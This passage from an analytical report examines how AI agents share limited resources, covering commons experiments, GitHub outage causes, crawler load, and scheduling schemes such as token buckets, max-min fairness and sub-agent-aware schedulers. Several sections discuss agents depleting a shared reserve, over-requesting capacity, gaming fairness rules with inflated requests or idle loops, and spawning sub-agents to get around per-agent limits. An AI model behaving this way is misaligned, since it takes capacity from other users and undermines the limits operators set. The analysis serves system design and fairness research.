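GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) was an earlier test of whether AI agents could preserve a shared stock, such as fish in a lake. Only a small fraction of models succeeded, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models being unable to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Later studies suggest that scarcity matters. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote and voted on their own rules, which helped the group survive when there was plenty but not when the stock couldn't support everyone.

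*Draining the Energy Commons* shows how scarcity changed the behavior of agents that could not communicate. In each run, four copies of one model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds and together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it per round. The experiment varied only how fast the reserve could refill. The agents kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least as much as they needed. When their needs exceeded its maximum refill rate by 10 or 20 percent, all three models tested drew it down, although they could have used less or contributed spare energy.

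The study measured the damage as a reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve refills fastest. It also calculated what agents would do if they considered only their own electricity supply. In that calculation, a patient agent values each round at 95 percent of the one before, and an impatient agent at 90 percent.

| Agents | Reserve gap, needs 10% too high | Reserve gap, needs 20% too high |
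|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated: self-interested and patient | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated: self-interested and impatient | 0.356 | 0.582 |

Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, because patient, self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve. The models' results look more like those of agents that give too little weight to later rounds, but this similarity doesn't show how the models reasoned. The models also didn't know how long the run would last, so an agent that expected it to end soon would have had a reason to take more.

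### Greed, obedience or poor foresight

An agent might request too much for at least three reasons. It might take more for itself without being told to, which would be greed in a loose sense. It might be following a prompt that rewards its own performance. Or it might misjudge how much the other agents will request, or how those requests will affect the system.

The evidence for obedience is the strongest of the three. The programs in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* changed their behavior sharply with the attitude in the prompt, and the five service agents caused more throttling when their own task took priority. But Willis and colleagues didn't test a neutral prompt, so their results don't show how the models behave by default. The alliance on the GPU isn't evidence of greed either, because the agents in that experiment were told to act as selfish profit maximizers.

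In the compute experiment, the throttling that remained under the system-first instructions could have come from bad guesses about what other agents would ask for, even if every agent obeyed the instructions. The group can avoid the throttle in many ways, such as one agent asking for 8 teraflops and the other four for 3 each, so the agents have to guess who will ask for less. Each agent's first goal is to avoid the throttle, but it must ask for at least 2 teraflops, so it can't succeed if the other four ask for more than 18 in total. An agent that expects this can pursue only its second goal, the quality of its own task, which favors asking for 8.

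An experimenter could distinguish the three explanations by comparing two conditions. In both, the prompt would tell the agent to maximize the total score of all five services, but only one would show it the others' requests before it chooses. If the experimenter has the other four ask for 4 teraflops each, and all the services benefit equally from compute, an agent that sees those requests should also ask for 4. Repeating the experiment with agents that pursue only their own scores wouldn't separate the explanations. Asking for 8 always brings such an agent the most compute, so a greedy agent, an obedient one and one with poor foresight could all ask for 8.

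| Main cause of over-requesting | Prompt rewards own score | Prompt rewards group score, others' requests hidden | Prompt rewards group score, others' requests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | More than 4 | More than 4 | More than 4 |
| Obedience | More than 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Poor foresight | More than 4 | More than 4 | About 4 |

The system-first version of the compute experiment most closely resembles the condition with hidden requests, where greed and poor foresight predict the same result. GovSim addressed foresight differently, with a hint. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the hint showed an agent what would happen to the resource if every agent took as much as that agent was about to take, but not what the others would actually do.

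An agent that could see the others' requests and still asked for too much might have made an arithmetic mistake. The experimenter could check by having it choose the request for another service instead of its own. If it again asked for more than 4, it would be miscalculating rather than favoring itself.

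## Overloads seen in deployed systems

An overload in a deployed system resembles the case of Anthropic's job queue only if AI agents sent the traffic and were competing with one another for capacity. *HiveMind* describes the closest match, a failure in which eleven coding agents shared one rate-limited service. Larger and better-known overloads have involved GitHub or crawlers that collect data for AI companies, but on present evidence none of them meets both conditions.

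### Crawlers that collect training data

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and the image library Wikimedia Commons, said in a post republished by The Signpost (2025) that demand for its multimedia bandwidth had grown steadily since early 2024. It attributed the growth largely to crawlers (programs that download web pages by following links) that copy images for AI models. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reported that demand had risen 50 percent since January 2024.

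Bots accounted for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, so they generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic per page view as people did. The Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 slides, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, explain why. Wikimedia has two main data centers and five caching centers, which store copies of pages that readers often request. A person usually wants a popular page, which a caching center can supply. A crawler visits any page it finds a link to, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of its requests have to go to a main data center.

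Wikimedia's systems can absorb large surges of readers, but a higher everyday load leaves less spare capacity for them. The surges can also use a lot of resources. When a big news event brings readers to one article, editors keep changing it, so the caching centers have to keep fetching new copies.

The Foundation looked into the bots after noticing that little of the resource-intensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, as a browser normally would. The lack of JavaScript activity suggests that a request didn't come from an ordinary browser, but it doesn't show who sent the request or why. The 65 percent therefore covers all bots, and the share for AI crawlers alone must be smaller.

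Most crawlers are conventional programs whose developers decide which links they follow and how fast, with no language model choosing the next request. Some AI agents browse the web for their users, but the Foundation's figures don't separate them from other bots. Crawler traffic is therefore evidence of how heavy automated use affects a shared service, but not of how agents decide what to request.

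Crawlers also have little reason to race, because a web page, unlike a job slot, is still there after a crawler has copied it. The problem is closer to the overgrazed pasture, because a crawler's owner gets the data while the website pays for most of the bandwidth. Some sites try to correct this imbalance by imposing puzzles or payments.

Scraping, the bulk copying of a site's content, can also prolong an overload that began for another reason. During a GitHub outage on 17 August 2026, about half of all requests for archives and raw files failed at the peak, compared with about 20 percent of requests to the website and the API (the interface that programs use). GitHub's incident summary, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), lists scraping of archive downloads as one cause of the slow recovery. The summary doesn't identify the scrapers or their purpose.

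### Whether agents caused GitHub's outages

The August outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and renewed a claim that coding agents were overwhelming GitHub. Tuman (2026), in *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix*, blamed agents that make thousands of API calls a second, but gave no data. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* linked the growth in traffic to AI-written code more cautiously. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a project.)

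GitHub itself supports part of the claim. In *An update on GitHub availability*, a post from April, GitHub (2026) wrote that agentic development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025, and that this change in how people build software was the main reason it needed more capacity. GitHub had started a plan in October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale.

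That statement links agents to growth, and growth strains servers, but neither link shows what caused a particular outage. GitHub's explanations of individual overloads are more specific.

| Date in 2026 | What overloaded | Cause or contributor that GitHub identified |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Database for logins and user settings | Two updated client apps, a cache change and a model release |
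| 27 April | Search | Probably a botnet attack |
| 19 May | Component shared by Copilot services | A newly enabled feature |
| 6 August | Service that starts automated jobs | A routine deployment that briefly reduced capacity |
| 17 August | Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers | A new traffic peak and a component that failed to scale |
| 26 August | Database for automated jobs | A burst of events during a daily peak |

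GitHub doesn't attribute any of the six to AI agents competing with one another. Agents may well have sent part of the traffic on 17 and 26 August, since GitHub links its growth to them, but it doesn't say how much in its explanations.

*Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues* attributes the February overload partly to two popular apps, whose new releases unintentionally sent more than ten times as many read requests as before. The load rose only as users installed the updates, so the increase wasn't obvious at first. GitHub had also shortened the time before it refreshed cached user settings from 12 hours to 2, which could make refreshes up to six times as frequent. Low weekend traffic hid the problem until Monday, when another model release added to the load. Engineers soon identified the cache change but took much longer to work out why reads kept increasing. GitHub didn't name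 the apps, so it's unclear whether either was a coding agent.

Conventional retry code caused much of the overload during the 17 August outage at GitHub. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) traces the start of the outage to a traffic peak and a component in one data center that didn't scale with it. Delayed replies then triggered a bug in the code editor VS Code. The bug could turn one failed request for access credentials for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, into many more. Traffic to the service that issues these credentials rose from a normal 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. That total alone could have been mistaken for the work of a swarm of agents. The evidence for a fault in particular client software was that Copilot still worked through GitHub's command-line tool and its own app.

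The retries also outlasted the original problem, much as in a metastable failure. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the credential service didn't fully recover until 21:02. Engineers blocked the requests that set off the retries and then let traffic back in gradually. GitHub has since begun applying retry limits and budgets between its services.

The overload of 6 August involved an actual job queue, in GitHub Actions, which runs automated tests and builds. According to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026), a bug assigned jobs that had already been revoked to runners, the programs that carry out the jobs. The runners kept retrying those jobs instead of picking up valid ones, so the backlog grew. Wasted attempts reduced useful throughput, as they can in a flood of polls, but the runners were following a faulty assignment, not competing for slots.

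The number of incidents is a poor measure of load. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents in October, up from five in August, but two of the August incidents began at outside suppliers, a database provider and an AI model provider.

### How much of GitHub's growth comes from agents

Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. In public counts, agents account for only a small part of an earlier rise. According to Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), weekly public commits rose from 27.7 million in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March 2026. Claude Code's commits rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million, which accounts for about 8 percent of the total increase. All AI coding tools combined produced about 5 percent of public commits.

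Agents seem to account for a higher share of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found that 21 percent of sampled public pull requests carried an agent's mark, in data through 31 October, down from the 32.5 percent Amplifying had reported about five weeks earlier. A drop that large could come from changes in the sample as well as in agents' activity. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* points out that such counts also miss AI-written work that developers submit under their own accounts.

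Even an exact count of commits wouldn't show how much load agents create. An agent may read files, check whether a build has finished and retry failed calls many times before it makes one commit. If agents made 5 percent of commits but sent 19 times as many requests per commit as people did, they would send half of all requests. GitHub hasn't published how many requests agents and people send per commit.

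GitHub's published figures look more like growth than competition for a fixed number of slots, because completed work rose too. Merged pull requests went from a peak of 90 million a month in the April post to about 130 million in the August post. GitHub's chart shows completed Actions runs rising from between roughly 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million.

Commits grew faster than merges, however, from about 16 for each merged pull request in the April figures to about 22 in the August ones. Agents may be saving their work in smaller steps, or more of what they write may never be merged. Many commits are never part of a pull request, so the ratio can't show whether the extra commits were waste.

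In its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI attributes a July outage of an internal package server to a sustained high volume of agent activity. That explanation points to load, but it doesn't establish that there was competition for the server's capacity.

### When sessions share one limit

Agents that share a rate-limited account or credential can run out of capacity on a server that isn't busy. Each session's requests count against the same limit and leave less for the others, even if no agent intends to compete.

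GitHub's own agents have had similar problems. On 9 April, jobs for Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, were repeatedly delayed. GitHub bypassed a faulty cache and moved API traffic to an authentication method less exposed to rate limits (GitHub, 2026). It also added separate limits for individual endpoints and began improving the isolation between limits. On 19 May, a newly enabled feature made enough calls to a shared component to exceed its rate limits during business hours. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that about 24 percent of remote sessions failed to start at the peak. These agent sessions were among the things affected by the extra load, which GitHub attributed to the feature rather than the sessions.

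PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) shows how easily someone can blame agents for traffic they didn't send. The developer describes more than twenty agent sessions that had used his personal access credential for GitLab, another code-hosting site, so GitLab counted their requests together with his. GitLab began refusing requests soon after new limits for its Free plan took effect on 19 October. One refusal cited a limit of 100 requests a minute, or fewer than five each if divided equally among twenty sessions and one person.

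For an afternoon, the developer was convinced that the agents were responsible, and he began giving them separate accounts. The sessions were idle all night, but GitLab rejected his requests again within minutes of his starting work the next morning. He asked one of the agents to find out what was still sending requests.

GitLab's replies include a running count of the requests counted against a user's allowance. The agent checked this number every ten seconds, which itself used about 6 percent of the allowance. It also monitored connections from the server where the agent sessions ran, and an agent on the developer's Mac recorded every second for five minutes which programs there contacted GitLab. The server made no calls apart from the checks. The automated build machines polled constantly, but they used their own credentials, and the developer's count didn't rise while they polled.

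Then the request count jumped from 9 to 78 in ten seconds while the developer was opening merge requests (GitLab's equivalent of pull requests) in his browser. Eight minutes later it went from 94 to 130, and GitLab refused a request. Each page loads its contents through an estimated 25 to 35 smaller requests. At 30 requests a page, opening a fourth page within a minute would exceed the limit.

The trace rules out the agents' own requests as the cause only for that morning. The agents had also been working the previous afternoon, when nobody measured their requests, so they may have caused the earlier refusals. They also contributed indirectly to the morning's traffic, because the developer was reviewing merge requests they had opened. Agents that make few requests themselves can still increase the load by giving people more to review.

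### What an operator has to record

To tell a race from ordinary growth, an operator has to know which agent sent each request. When twenty sessions share a credential, the server's log shows one very active user. Separate credentials would solve this, and recording the client software and its version would also help. GitHub could have compared old and new versions of the two apps in February if its logs had included the versions. Visitors who haven't logged in are the hardest to identify. *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026), a GitHub notice from 9 November, attributes the timeouts to such a surge but doesn't identify its source. An operator then has to use network addresses and behavior to infer who sent the requests.

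Each request should also include a job number and an attempt number, so that a thousand separate jobs can be distinguished from one job tried a thousand times. The log should include refusals and the reason for each, because "no slot is free" and "the server didn't answer in time" point to different problems. Refused requests may never reach the server that does the work. In its June availability report, GitHub (2026) says that a gateway in front of its main application now handles about 97 percent of its API rate limiting. Logs from the application alone would therefore omit most of those refusals.

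The last thing to record is useful throughput for each kind of work. If a service handles 99 reads for every write and all the writes fail, its overall failure rate is only 1 percent. In August, GitHub began tracking failed merges, reviews and comments individually because large numbers of successful reads could hide them.

The table shows how these records could help distinguish three causes of a rise in requests. The numbers are invented and cover one hour on a job queue.

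| Recorded in one hour | Normal | Growth | Race for slots | Retry loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Different jobs requested | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Total requests | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Refusals because no slot was free | 1,800 | 3,600 | 19,800 | 1,900 |
| Requests that timed out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Jobs finished | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
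| Requests per finished job | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

With growth, requests and finished jobs rise together. The race and the retry loop produce the same total number of requests, but the race leads to many refusals for lack of a slot, while the retry loop leads to timeouts and fewer finished jobs. A server could have both problems at once, because a race that uses up enough of the server's capacity would also cause timeouts.

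A log like the one in the race column doesn't prove that the agents were responding to one another, since twenty daemons set to poll rapidly by default would produce the same log. The operator would also have to check whether the agents poll more slowly when they have no rivals. If they don't, changing a default setting may be enough to reduce the load.

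## Rationing at the server: waiting lists, rate limits and fair shares

An operator can make rapid polling pointless by keeping a waiting list. An agent submits its job once, and the server adds the job to the list, runs it when its turn comes and notifies the agent. If the server numbers each job and ignores repeats, asking again doesn't move the job up the list, so an agent has no reason to do it even if requests are free.

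In the earlier illustration, a server has 1,000 units of capacity a second, and each message uses 1 unit and each job 100. With a waiting list, a job also needs one request and one notification, which brings its total to 102 units, so the server runs 9.8 jobs a second however many agents are waiting. When twenty agents each polled 30 times a second, it ran 4. With a waiting list, the 117 jobs accepted in Anthropic's run would have needed 117 requests and 117 notifications, plus one request for each job that was never accepted.

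*HiveMind* contains a small waiting list of this kind for calls to a language model. Its scheduler counts the calls in progress and makes new ones wait if the count has reached a limit. Each time a call finishes, the scheduler wakes one waiting call. When the limit rises, it wakes all of them so that they can check the count against the new limit.

A waiting list works best if the agent submits the complete job when it joins. If the server only announces a free slot and waits for the agent to claim it, the slot stays empty if the agent has crashed. The agent also needs a way to receive notifications, such as the Monitor feature in Claude Code. If it has none, the server can keep the agent's request open until there is news, so the agent waits on one connection instead of sending thousands of requests.

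The order of the list matters too. If one agent submits 90 jobs and nine others then submit one each, a first-come, first-served list makes those nine jobs wait behind all 90. If the server takes one job from each agent in turn, the nine jobs are among the first ten to run.

A waiting list removes the polls, but it doesn't add capacity. If 120 jobs arrive every hour and the server can run 100, the list holds 480 jobs after a day, and a new job waits almost five hours. The operator then needs admission control, which means accepting only as many jobs as the server can finish and refusing the rest when they arrive. An early refusal with an estimate of the wait is more useful to an agent than a place in a list that never gets shorter.

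### Limiting requests with a token bucket

Many requests, such as reading a file or checking a price, are too brief for a waiting list to be worthwhile. For these, operators usually set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one user or agent may make in a given time. A common version is the token bucket. (A token here is a permit to send one request, not a word fragment.) The bucket holds up to b permits and gains r new ones each second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses or delays a request that arrives when the bucket is empty. An agent that starts with a full bucket can therefore make

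requests in t seconds ≤ b + rt

With r at 1 and b at 10, an agent gets at most 3,610 requests through in an hour, compared with the 108,000 that a daemon sends at 30 a second. An agent that has sent nothing for ten seconds can still send ten requests at once.

The bucket also prevents bursts that simpler limits allow. If a server allows 60 requests per clock minute, an agent can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. That is 120 requests in two seconds, whereas the bucket would allow 12.

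A rate limit reduces the number of requests the server accepts, but not the number it receives. If twenty daemons ignore refusals and keep sending 30 requests a second each, the server in the illustration still runs only 4 jobs a second, unless refusals take less work than other answers. With a gateway in front that uses a hundredth of a unit to refuse each request, the server runs 9.7 jobs a second.

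Delaying a reply can work better than refusing the request. When an agent exceeds the limit, HiveMind holds its request until there is room, so the agent only experiences a slow reply. A daemon that waits for each reply before sending its next request then slows to the permitted rate, whether or not the model that wrote it included code to handle rate limits. A daemon could get around this by opening many connections at once, so the operator has to limit connections as well.

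### When requests differ in cost

A limit on requests treats a short question and a long report as equal, although they can put very different loads on a server. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, a scheduler for AI agents that share GPUs, propose a measure based on memory. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results in GPU memory for every token it has read or written so far. The amount grows with each new token. For a request with p tokens to read and d tokens to write, adding up the memory used at each step gives approximately

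memory cost = pd + d²/2

The table applies the formula to three invented requests.

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | Memory cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 105,000 |
| Long document, short answer | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 1,005,000 |
| Long answer | 5,100 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 38,000,000 |

A request limit counts each of these three requests once. A limit on total tokens separates the short question from the other two but treats those two as equal, although by this measure the long answer puts 38 times as much load on the server. Giving written tokens more weight than read ones narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the load grows with the square of the answer's length.

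Even a good formula may not carry over from one model to another, because the right charge per token depends on the model. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPUs work on 32 requests at a time and increased each request's context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each generation step took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long with two of the models, but only 1.1 times as long with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which compresses its stored context.

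A limit on concurrent work avoids some of these difficulties, because a long request occupies its place for longer. An agent limited to five requests at once can complete 150 a minute if each takes two seconds, but only five a minute if each takes a minute. Nobody has to estimate beforehand how much work a request will take. The limit still doesn't account for differences in how much memory or processor time requests use while they run, so operators often combine several limits. HiveMind's defaults for Anthropic's models, for example, are 50 requests a minute, 80,000 tokens a minute and five requests at once.

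### Dividing capacity when demand exceeds it

Fixed limits don't determine how to share a server when demand exceeds its capacity. The standard rule for this is max-min fairness. The server first offers every user an equal share. Users who want less get what they asked for, and the server divides the remainder equally among the others. It repeats this until it has no capacity left or nobody wants more.

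Suppose four agents ask for 10, 30, 80 and 80 units of a capacity of 100. An equal share is 25. The first agent asked for only 10, which leaves 90 for the other three, or 30 each. The second agent gets all it asked for, and the last two get 30 instead of 80.

Proportional division might seem just as fair, but it lets an agent increase its share by exaggerating its request. In this case the agents asked for 200 units in total, so each would get half of what it requested.

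| Real demand | Max-min share | Proportional share | Proportional share if the last agent asks for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| 80 | 30 | 40 | 29 |
| 80 | 30 | 40 | 57 |

If the last agent asks for 160, its proportional share rises from 40 to 57 at the expense of the other three. Under max-min fairness it would still get 30. In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides on sharing data centers, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues call this property strategy-proofness, meaning that users gain nothing by asking for more than they need. They pair it with a guarantee that each of n users can have at least 1/n of the resource. Under this rule, the five service agents that shared 20 teraflops in the over-requesting experiment would each have received 4, even if all had asked for 8.

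Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating its needs, but one that overestimates them can still harm the others. If the agent that needs 10 units asks for 30 to be safe, all four requests exceed the equal share, and each agent gets 25. The cautious agent leaves 15 units unused, and the other three lose 5 each.

The server could measure what agents use instead of relying on what they request, but users can manipulate measurements too. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example at 80 percent of capacity. Some users ran loops that did nothing to reach the target. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for two kinds of task, users who found one quota too low disguised their work as the other kind. An AI agent that can write a polling daemon could presumably also write a useless loop to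 inflate its measured use.

The guarantee against exaggeration also assumes a fixed set of users with fixed demands. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) argues that jobs in a real cluster come and go, and that how soon they finish depends on the resources the scheduler gives them. A false request can therefore change who is competing later, which the simple proof doesn't cover. Agents that submit jobs throughout the day are in this situation, so the guarantee is a good reason to prefer max-min fairness but doesn't prove that agents can't game it.

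### Sharing several resources at once

Jobs usually need both processors and memory, but one may need mostly processors and another mostly memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and that fraction is the user's dominant share. The scheduler tries to make the dominant shares equal.

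In one example, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks take the largest share of. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler always runs the next task for the user who currently has the smaller share of their dominant resource.

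| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each has two-thirds of the resource it needs most. If they split the machine in half, with 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes each, A would have room for 2.25 tasks and B for 1.5. Both run more tasks by sharing because they mainly need different resources.

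The same method could divide a limit on requests and tokens. Suppose two agents share an account with HiveMind's default limits of 50 requests and 80,000 tokens a minute. One sends requests of 400 tokens and the other sends requests of 8,000. If each had half of both limits, the first could send 25 requests a minute and the second 5. Equal dominant shares would let them send 40 and 8, with each using 80 percent of the limit it draws on most.

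The calculation can give a user more tasks than will fit when the resources are on separate machines. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, divide the same 9 processors and 18 gigabytes between a server with 1 processor and 14 gigabytes and another with 8 processors and 4 gigabytes. Each server then has room for only one of A's tasks, so A can't run the three that the calculation gives it. Their revised method equalizes each user's share of the whole pool, subject to what fits on each server, and they prove that users still gain nothing by misreporting their needs, even if they coordinate.

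Many clusters have avoided such calculations by dividing each machine into identical slots and sharing those out. In tests by Ghodsi and colleagues, slots either left machines partly idle or overloaded them, depending on how many slots each machine had. A job queue that counts only slots may have the same problem if its jobs differ much in size.

### Scheduling eleven coding agents

HiveMind grew out of a failure on 15 April 2026. Its developers had started eleven Claude Code agents to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. All eleven used one Anthropic API key through a single network proxy, a program that passes messages between the agents and the provider. Eight agents finished, but three failed, two when their connections were reset and one after a gateway error. The failures wasted 15 minutes of work and about 135,000 tokens, or about 45,000 per failed agent.

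The paper attributes the failures to poor coordination and says all eleven agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a rerun with staggered starts. Reset connections and gateway errors can also come from a faulty proxy or an unrelated problem at the provider, and a provider enforcing a rate limit normally returns a specific refusal instead.

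The scheduler they built is itself a proxy, which agents can use without changes to their code. It has these parts:

- Admission control limits how many calls are in progress and makes the rest wait.
- Rate tracking counts requests and tokens over the past minute, reads the remaining allowance from the provider's replies, and pauses agents before it runs out.
- Backpressure lowers the number of simultaneous calls when replies slow down or fail, and raises it again with additive increase and multiplicative decrease. If at least half of the last 20 calls fail, a circuit breaker stops all calls for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test.
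- Token budgets give each agent a ceiling. The scheduler warns an agent at 85 percent of its budget, and at 100 percent it saves the agent's state and stops it.
- A priority queue puts urgent tasks first, then cheaper ones, then older ones, and holds back tasks that depend on unfinished work.

The proxy also retries failed calls with exponential backoff and jitter, so an agent never sees an error that a later attempt resolves.

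To test the scheduler, its developers simulated both the provider and the agents. Each agent made a series of calls and failed at the first error it couldn't recover from. In some tests, the provider also returned random errors.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
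| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The drop in failures is large, but the agents without HiveMind were unusually fragile. They seem not to have retried calls at all, while the harness that Joshi described can try a call up to 18 times. HiveMind's developers argue that separate retries by each agent would collide and trigger the limit again, but they didn't test agents that retry on their own with jitter. The results show that scheduling with retries is much better than neither, but they don't show that a central scheduler is better than agents that retry this way.

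The test modeled on the April failure, with eleven agents and 13 percent random errors, is even weaker evidence about competition. With no other agents present, an agent making ten calls in a session would have a 75 percent chance of hitting at least one random error, about the same as the 73 percent that failed. The tests without random errors are better evidence, because their failures came from the provider's limits.

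The developers then repeated the eleven-agent test with parts of the scheduler switched off.

| Configuration | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete scheduler | 0 |
| Without admission control | 0 |
| Without rate tracking | 0 |
| Without backpressure | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Admission control alone | 9 |

Retries helped the most. This surprised the developers, who had expected admission control to be enough. The complete scheduler lost no agents in this comparison but two in the main test of the same scenario, so differences of one or two agents mean little. The scenario also favors retries, since trying again is the right response to a random error. Rate tracking or admission control might have mattered more in a test where the rate limit was the only obstacle.

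Two small tests used real models running on local servers, with ten agents making three calls each. The HiveMind proxy added little delay, less than 3 milliseconds per request. The tests can't show that it prevents failures, because no agent failed in the reported runs, with or without it. The local servers already queued requests internally, so the agents didn't need another scheduler.

An agent with the API key could bypass HiveMind, just as it could bypass a shared retry layer, so the operator would have to keep the key in the proxy, where the agents can't access it.

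### Sub-agents as a way around limits

If every agent gets an equal share, a user can get more by running more agents. Suppose ten users share 100 units and run one agent each, so each gets 10. If one user's agent starts nine sub-agents, there are nineteen agents, and that user's ten get about 53 units in total, while every other user drops to about 5. Token buckets have the same weakness if each agent has its own, because ten agents can then make 36,100 requests in an hour instead of 3,610.

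An agent may start sub-agents simply because its task divides well, but the effect on other users is the same as if it were deliberately evading the limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the user responsible for all the agents, and sub-agents have to divide that user's share.

Duru, the scheduler that Lee and colleagues designed, comes close to this. It groups each agent that starts a task, the root agent, with all the sub-agents that follow from it. If G GPU workers serve N active root agents, and one of those tasks has k agents waiting or running, then each of the k is entitled to this fraction of a worker:

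share per agent = min(1, G ÷ (N × k))

With four workers and eight root agents, each task is entitled to half a worker. If a task has five active agents, each gets a tenth of a worker, and starting five more would reduce that to a twentieth. The scheduler compares the service each task was entitled to with the work it has completed, measured as the time the same work would take on an otherwise empty machine. It then serves the task that has fallen furthest behind. Measuring work in time avoids having to decide how much each token should count, and the scheduler doesn't need to predict how much an agent will do next.

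Lee and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on three models and two kinds of GPU, with more demand for memory than the GPUs could meet. They measured slowdown relative to a fair share at the 99th percentile, which reflects the worst-off agents. Over 15 combinations, Duru reduced this slowdown by 44 percent on average compared with a recent scheduler that limits admissions. Throughput was between 92 and 127 percent of that scheduler's. In one combination, the worst-off agents did worse under Duru because other agents' long prompts slowed them even after admission.

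Their measurements also show that a limit can hide a delay without removing it. The earlier scheduler prevented overcrowding on its GPUs, but at high load its most delayed agents, especially those with short tasks, spent most of their time waiting for admission. An operator who timed only the requests the GPUs had accepted would have missed that wait.

The sessions were recordings, so no agent could react to the rule, and the tests don't show how well it resists evasion. Duru's formula gives a share to each root agent, so a user who starts ten root agents would still get ten shares unless the operator divides capacity among users first.

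Separate credentials let an operator tell sessions apart, but they may also give each session its own allowance. The extra level would prevent that by setting one common limit for all of a user's credentials. Smaller limits for each agent can then stop one faulty daemon from using up the user's whole allowance. These limits don't help if people can open as many accounts as they like, so the operator must also make accounts costly or tie them to real customers.

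### What strict limits waste

A limit low enough to prevent overload at busy times can slow agents down even when the server is idle. With r at 1 and b at 10, an agent that needs 200 quick requests to start a task takes more than three minutes to send them, even if it has the server to itself. Raising b to 200 would let it send them all at once, but if twenty agents did so together, they would send 4,000 requests, four times what the server in the illustration can answer in a second. Limits that tighten only when the server is busy avoid much of this conflict. Max-min fairness works this way, because it lets an agent use whatever capacity the others leave.

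Reserving capacity for important work has a similar drawback, because the reserved capacity can sit idle. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends separate computing pools for agents of different priority, so that background agents can't starve those that serve a waiting user. It also recommends tracking each agent's token use and raising an alarm when signals such as queue length and concurrent work together indicate trouble. This is a vendor's advice, without measurements. If one pool of 50 units serves user-facing agents that need 10, and another pool of 50 serves background agents that want 90, the two pools deliver 60 units of work, while a shared pool would deliver 100. The 40 idle units are available immediately when more users arrive, whereas a shared pool full of background jobs may take a while to clear.

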